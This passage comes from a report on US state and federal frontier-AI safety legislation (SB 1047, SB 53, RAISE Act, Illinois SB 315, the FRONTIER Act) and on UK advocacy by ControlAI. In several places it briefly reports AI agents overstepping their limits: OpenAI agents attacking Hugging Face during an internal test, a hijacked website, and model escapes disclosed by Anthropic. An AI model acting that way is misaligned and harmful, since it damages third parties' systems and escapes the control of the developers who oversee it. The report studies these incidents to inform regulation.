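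A developer that couldn't certify this had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. It couldn't train or release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would write standards and review developers' yearly certifications.

In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that the safety protocols resembled the frameworks companies had already adopted. The difference was that the state would have a say in whether a protocol was good enough. Anthropic refused to support this version, arguing that nobody yet knew which practices worked. It admitted that it had found "many ambiguities" in its own policy when first applying it to a product launch.

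Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own protocol. The state could act if the company didn't follow the protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider how good the protocol was when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop the new division, give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and remove whistleblower duties that covered contractors.

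Wiener said his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). They dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill, sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and tied a company's liability to the quality of its protocol. In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

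On the same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it opposed the bill. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies and engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but didn't say what was wrong with the protocols themselves.

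The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also wrote to Wiener, warning that the bill would hinder investment. Some members of his own party in Congress also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the veto message quoted by the California State Assembly, he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks, and he wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument against the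 bill by writing that a California-only approach might well be justified.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in a joint statement that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### The governor's report and SB 53

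Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53, which kept only two parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to this version, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025.

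The experts published their report in June, and in July Wiener amended SB 53 to require safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reporting. The sponsors could then say they were only asking for what the governor's own experts had recommended. In its letter to the California State Assembly, the Secure AI Project made this argument almost line by line, quoting the report on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers and then pointing to the matching part of SB 53. It also acknowledged that the report didn't endorse any particular bill.

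The bill's opponents also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations pointed out that it advised against using size to decide which companies to cover and warned about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities.

In mid-July, the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter by adding yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The experts had called for third-party assessment, and the committee also noted that New York's legislature had just passed a bill with audits. But the committee exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal that month.

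By September most of the changes favoured the bill's opponents. According to the California State Assembly, the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". In July, trade associations had objected to protecting contractors, to letting the attorney general redefine which companies the law covered, and to requiring a separate report when companies already published system cards. They got their way on all three in the final text, but Wiener didn't give them the 60-day grace period they wanted for fixing violations.

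| Provision | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Kept, but the company decides what is in it | Anthropic |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules |
| Outside audits | Yes | Restored in July, dropped by September | The experts and the Assembly committee wanted outside assessment |
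| New state board | Yes | Dropped | Anthropic |
| Liability tied to the safety plan | Yes, from August | Dropped | Anthropic had asked for this provision |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anthropic asked for 15 days, the committee for faster warnings |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only certain employees | Anthropic and trade associations |
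| Published report with each new model | No | Added | The experts and the sponsors |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Kept | Economic Security California Action wanted to keep it |

SB 53 looks much more like Anthropic's letter of July 2024 than like the bill the sponsors first backed. That doesn't prove Anthropic was responsible, because the trade associations wanted some of the same changes and the governor had already vetoed the stricter approach. The final law also leaves out the liability provision that Anthropic called the core of its proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines for companies that break their plans, but not for those that follow weak ones.

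The maximum fines also shrank. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, the cheapest that SB 1047 covered, fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. The comparison is inexact because SB 1047's fines were mainly for actual harm or an imminent threat to the public, while under SB 53 a company can also be fined just for breaking its own framework.

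Two of the less noticed cuts matter more since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in 2026. The July 2025 version would have made companies report losing control of a model if this damaged someone's property, but the final law requires a report only if someone is injured or killed. The earlier version also required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. They now send the state a confidential summary instead.

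The changes didn't do much to address Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, which was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The trade associations reasonably complained about this. Newsom may have cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered, or the experts' report may have reassured him.

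In September, Anthropic became the first large AI company to support the bill, KQED reported. Anthropic told the Assembly that the bill would put into law what it and several rivals already did. It argued that without such a law, companies might be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it that month. The Senate had voted unanimously for an earlier version without safety frameworks, so adding them lost Wiener some votes but did not stop the bill from passing.

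### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Encode also worked on, began as a tougher bill than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 protected contractors who reported problems, gave companies 72 hours to report incidents and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, according to the California State Assembly. It also required yearly outside audits.

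Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December only after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. The changes cut the fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, and removed the audits, which California had also dropped. Unlike SB 53, the New York law kept the 72-hour deadline.

Illinois was the first state to keep the audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law is largely modelled on California's and New York's, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits start in January 2028. Only the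 attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors will check whether a company is following its own safety framework. These audits could show whether a company does what it says, which groups like The Midas Project can rarely determine from public documents. They won't do much about a framework that promises very little. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who therefore has some reason not to be too strict.

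OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability, standards and open-source work, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In California the year before, Anthropic had been the only large developer on the Assembly's list of supporters. OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, according to the blog anintent, a weak source that attributes the claim to another website. If the claim is true, OpenAI may prefer audits to lawsuits.

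Capitol News Illinois reported that advocates stood with Pritzker as he signed the bill (Dougherty, 2026), but their presence is little evidence of what they contributed. The influence of earlier state laws is better documented. Two other states had already written definitions and reporting rules, so Illinois legislators could reuse them and debate what to add. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so a developer would find it hard to avoid them all.

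The value of an audit requirement depends on the quality of the auditors, which two California bills tried to address. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. To encourage developers to accept these outside checks, it offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom had promoted the idea. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and limits on their conflicts of interest. In their original versions, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois made outside checks compulsory without offering developers anything in return.

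### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, that same year. On 21 August 2026, it said the law should go further. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor their models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

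The obvious explanation for OpenAI's request for new rules is the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier. The rules fit the attack closely because they would cover training and testing, while SB 53 focuses mostly on plans, reports and finished models. OpenAI may have learned from the attack. It may also have wanted to look responsible to regulators and investors. Either motive would probably have led to the same request.

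But the attack can't explain the whole change, because it began on 11 July and OpenAI had backed SB 315 before Pritzker signed it on 6 July. By then the company had accepted that a state could regulate frontier models and even require audits, a much bigger departure from its 2024 letter than anything it said in August.

The timing fits better with OpenAI wanting one standard. In 2024 OpenAI objected mainly to a patchwork of state laws. By mid-2026 California and New York had passed laws and Illinois was about to. OpenAI wanted other states to pass laws like SB 315 so that the rules would match, according to PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company that can't get a single federal law might reasonably settle for similar state ones. This explanation fits August less well, because stricter rules in California alone would make the patchwork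 worse, at least until other states copied them.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might also become a "moat" against smaller rivals. Critics had said the same of OpenAI's federal proposals in September. OpenAI had used this argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura's company might benefit from a law that made developers buy more control systems, though he was criticising the proposal.

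SB 53's main duties already exempt smaller companies, so requiring the extra protections would keep out start-ups only if California also lowered the revenue threshold or the start-ups grew past it. The requirement could affect OpenAI's large rivals sooner. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had a good reason to want a law that made its competitors adopt them too. Kimura also thought the extra protections might be necessary, and said of the two explanations that "both of those statements can exist at the same time".

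There is less evidence that outside pressure from advocacy groups influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's August request and The Midas Project's February complaint both concern models that the company is using internally, but nothing public shows that the complaint changed OpenAI's mind. The groups made a clearer contribution earlier, when the sponsors of SB 53 helped to pass the law while OpenAI was still opposing it. As a result, by 2026 the company could no longer choose between state regulation and none.

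## What have groups sought and won in Washington?

Congress has not passed a law like California's SB 53, but it could override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois at any time. Advocacy groups in Washington have therefore had to defend the state laws while asking for a federal one, and so far they have had more success with the defence.

### The closed forums of 2023

In 2023 the groups first had to find out what companies were telling senators. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from invited guests in sessions closed to the press and the public. Civil society was represented at the first forum, which union leaders and civil rights advocates attended along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman.

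Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that rates countries' AI policies, had objected in June in a joint letter with Encode. They asked Schumer to release the briefing materials, open later meetings to the public and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that he went ahead in private, that outsiders could not assess the claims made there, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

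This is a strong objection for any group that tries to check companies' claims. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system card with its safety framework because both were public. Nobody can make that kind of comparison with a remark to a senator in a closed room, so an executive who exaggerates there runs little risk of contradiction. Closed meetings do let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment and companies discuss security weaknesses, but neither benefit requires all nine meetings to be secret.

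Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and privacy failed partly because the secrecy kept the public from understanding the need for them. This is less convincing, because Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Congress often fails to act after public hearings too. Hickok herself had testified at a public House hearing in March 2023.

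Private access to lawmakers still matters. According to Axios' *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026), the current majority leader, John Thune, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei called him to discuss AI safety before publishing his September 2026 warning. Thune said they also discussed his own AI bill. Four days after the warning appeared, the advocacy groups made their own requests to Thune in an open letter.

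### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Civil society groups had campaigned against the moratorium, but so had Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties. The margin also overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

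An attempt to attach preemption to that year's defence bill failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The White House then tried to achieve preemption without Congress. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override parts of some state AI laws.

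The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed each of these moves. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that neither the president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the three moves is a statute.

But the administration can discourage state laws without winning that legal argument. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department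 and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may not have caused either outcome, but EPIC's legal argument did not help either law.

The most serious attempt in Congress was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published in June 2026 by two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors every six months.

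Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation objected to a House draft AI bill that would preempt some state laws, while two software industry associations supported it (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that tying state lawmakers' hands would be "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). In the same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on state laws.

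### Why groups with different fears could agree

A broad ban on state AI laws threatens almost every group. Encode would lose SB 53, Common Sense Media would lose state rules on children's chatbots, and unions would lose protections against automated management. They can oppose the ban together without agreeing on whether AI might cause extinction, but to write a federal law they would have to agree on which harms matter most, which companies to cover and what to give up.

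The groups have less in common when the ban is narrower. The June draft spared laws on civil rights, labour, consumer privacy and the use of AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project nevertheless told the Washington Examiner that it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That overstates the case, because the draft exempted much of what she listed and offered compulsory audits. The state lawmakers argued more carefully that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern is reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it isn't clear. For instance, a state that bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm may in practice be telling developers how to train them.

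Groups that worry most about catastrophe had more to gain from the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Someone with that view might accept a narrower preemption clause, and might then disagree with the unions.

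Some of the groups' allies in the states might accept one too. In November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children, but to put Washington in charge of risks of national and international scope, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported. The most obvious risks of that scope are catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it isn't clear that the governors' defence of state authority extended to SB 53.

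### The letter of 16 September 2026

The groups did manage to agree on some positive demands. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute to Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They made three demands of any federal law:

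- The government, not the companies, must set safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable".
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- Federal rules must be a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

The letter first cites the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts". From these the signatories conclude that the most advanced systems clearly present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They then argue that the law must compel transparency, because under a voluntary system companies decide how much to disclose. They name no incident, company or employee, so a sceptical aide would have nothing to look up, though most Senate offices would have known what they meant eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

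Of the groups' demands, the one for evaluation is best supported by the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check on finished products would have come too late to prevent the attack, and METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it. The letter's complaint that companies had not been fully open about such incidents was also fair, since OpenAI said nothing for weeks about the hijacked German website.

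The incidents and the employees' accounts are weaker evidence for existential risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers shows that its developer can't fully control it, which is alarming but a long way from extinction. Coxon's account was mainly a forecast. The word "plausibly" let Consumer Reports endorse the same sentence as Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI may kill everyone.

The signatories use the incidents to argue for government standards, but they also need to show that officials would write better rules than companies. They have good reasons for distrusting the companies but say almost nothing about the government's competence. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that a binding standard could lock in the wrong ones. The reply is that officials can change a standard if it proves wrong, and that companies can ignore standards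 they set for themselves.

The summer's events support the third demand least. If anything, they strengthen the case for national rules, because an agent that escapes in California can attack computers anywhere. The letter bases the demand instead on the worry that Congress will replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

The signatories did not specify which models to cover, what the standards should say or how large the fines should be. That probably made it possible for 20 organisations to sign, but senators had to settle those details, among others.

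### The Senate talks and the White House accord

Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described it as the most likely route to action that year. On 11 September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that they were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe. The government might also gain the power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Three days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* added that the commerce secretary might be able to send government auditors to test products.

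Versions of the first two demands were therefore under discussion before the groups wrote. A week after the letter, Thune told Axios that the parties still disagreed over whether companies should have to have their models tested before release, as Democrats wanted, or could choose, as his bill allowed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

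Democrats and the letter's signatories asked for much the same things, which fits the view of lobbying as help for legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. The letter gave Democrats 20 organisations to point to, but the overlap doesn't show that the groups had changed anyone's position.

The talks were at a standstill on 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that without agreement between the parties, any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Thune had not reintroduced his bill from earlier years, so the proposal was still a draft. If the groups' demands helped Democrats to hold out, the groups risked getting no federal law at all for the chance of a stronger one from the next Congress.

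On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes and the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The outside auditor is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Thune had told Axios a few days earlier that Trump preferred to let companies work out how to secure their own systems, which was almost the opposite of what the groups had asked the Senate for.

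### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Two days later, more than 50 groups wrote to Schumer and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, about who should chair the committees that handle AI. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that Demand Progress, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project organised the letter. The groups said prospective chairs should favour binding rules over voluntary pledges, oppose preemption of stronger state laws, and refuse money from the technology industry's super PACs.

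Lobbying over who chairs a committee makes sense because the chair decides which bills get a hearing. But the condition on money is awkward for Americans for Responsible Innovation because Carson has a role in Public First, which has received money from Anthropic.

Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress claimed a mandate, saying voters had "resoundingly rejected" letting AI executives write their own rules. The evidence for that is mixed. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. The clearest results were about data centres, with voters supporting restrictions on them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Those votes are weak evidence of their views on model audits.

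Neither leader had commented on the letter's request when Bolden reported it. On 1 December, Senate Democrats kept Schumer as leader instead of choosing Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hadn't said whether he supported the idea (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

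House members set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. It has 26 members, seven of them Republicans, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. They cited the attack on Hugging Face and the escapes that Anthropic had disclosed. They plan to work on bills and, after a serious incident, to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members. A caucus is an informal group that can't pass a bill or compel testimony, but its briefings could give advocacy groups and evaluators a chance to respond to a company's account within days, if they are invited.

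### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill closest to the groups' demands. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July as a narrower successor to the safety part of their June draft. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only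 whether a company follows its own framework.

If one of these licensed organisations found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Most fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. "Loss of control" of a model would count as an incident in itself, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable. In California, this counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

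As introduced, the bill would have partly met the groups' first demand, because an official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and mostly met the second. It would not have met the third, because Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new".

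On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse this by letting the bill override only state laws less protective than itself. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

This is the clearest recent movement towards the groups' position, and they had asked for it in both letters. But the election made Democratic votes more important. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, had said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan may have been responding to the groups, to her colleagues or to the new majority.

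| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Binding government standards | Mandatory independent evaluation | States free to go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Draft, no agreement reported | Under discussion | Disputed | Not on some catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | No | Outside auditor, but voluntary | Yes, since it has no legal force |
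| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, not passed | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Yes, for large developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | Outline, full text not released | No weakening reported | Yes, with additions | Yes |

Lieu has his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing a model it hadn't released. A group with technical staff could usefully point out gaps like this.

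### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI companies operate everywhere, so conflicting state laws impose costs without making anyone safer. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the information they can use to do it. He said smaller businesses would suffer most and some services might leave difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws could make America fall behind China.

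The tech trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the assumption that state laws are slowing adoption.

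The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That volume is a burden for a company that sells AI products in every state. But it is a weaker argument for overriding frontier safety laws, because there are only three, all similar, and they cover a handful of very large developers.

A harder objection for the groups is that a federal minimum would remove companies' main reason to support a federal law, because they would have to obey both the new federal rules and any stricter ones that a state added. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Lawyers could argue for years over a state law that required faster incident reports than the federal law but covered fewer kinds of incident.

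Butler proposes copying the strongest state protections into the federal law, so that states have less reason to go further, and letting courts deal with direct conflicts in the usual way. Audits might be a starting point. The Democratic representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

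The White House's objection is more basic. Trump has called the recent fears about AI a "hoax", and in September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Thune, who thinks the threats are real but also complains of "fear mongering", believes the president is "not really dug in". If Thune is wrong and Trump vetoes the bill, Congress would find it hard to override him. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. The bill's leading Republican author has not yet accepted the groups' third demand.

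## How do groups work in Britain, the European Union and international summits?

British groups have no law like SB 53 to enforce. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models but has not introduced them, so campaigners have been trying to persuade politicians, often one at a time, that Britain needs a law. The European Union has a law, and groups have argued about what it requires of developers in practice. International summits produce declarations and promises, and civil society groups often have trouble getting invited in the first place.

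### One briefing at a time

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmatch people and escape their control. It began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff write to members of both houses, meet those who agree, brief them on the risk of human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage supporters to speak in debates and propose legislation.

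By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The rate is high, but it covers only people who had agreed to meet and so were probably more receptive than average. At that rate 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 politicians signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

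The figures come largely from ControlAI, and lgonza and a co-author declare that they belong to a community that collaborates with it. They compared the campaign with eight earlier British ones and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters. But signatures are a poor measure of legislative success. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, with a far larger staff and 200,000 letter-writers, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and a climate law passed within three and a half years.

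ControlAI's statement is also milder than its campaign. It says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It doesn't call for a ban, so a politician could sign it and still oppose one.

The statement opens by citing AI companies' chief executives, scientists and Nobel laureates on the risk of extinction. Repeating the executives' warnings in a briefing doesn't make them stronger evidence. The scientists' views add some evidence, since many of them don't profit from AI, but their views are also judgements about a system nobody has built.

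Industry has had far better access to the government itself. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings between AI companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI is a little unfair because the group concentrates on backbenchers, who don't have to disclose their meetings. Access to ministers still matters, though, because they largely decide which bills become law.

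The briefings have produced activity in Parliament. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help in preparing a speech on superintelligence, and three weeks later Lord Hunt thanked it as he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties supported it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

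PauseAI's British branch, which organised the letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, has worked in similar ways on a smaller scale. It helped arrange a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and sent written evidence on the same cybersecurity bill (PauseAI UK, 2026).

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a similar bill for the United States. ControlAI prepared the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

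| | Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill, in the sponsors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other AI development | Bans automated AI research and restricts progress in hacking and three other skills | Pauses all advanced development until a new federal department sets rules |
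| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
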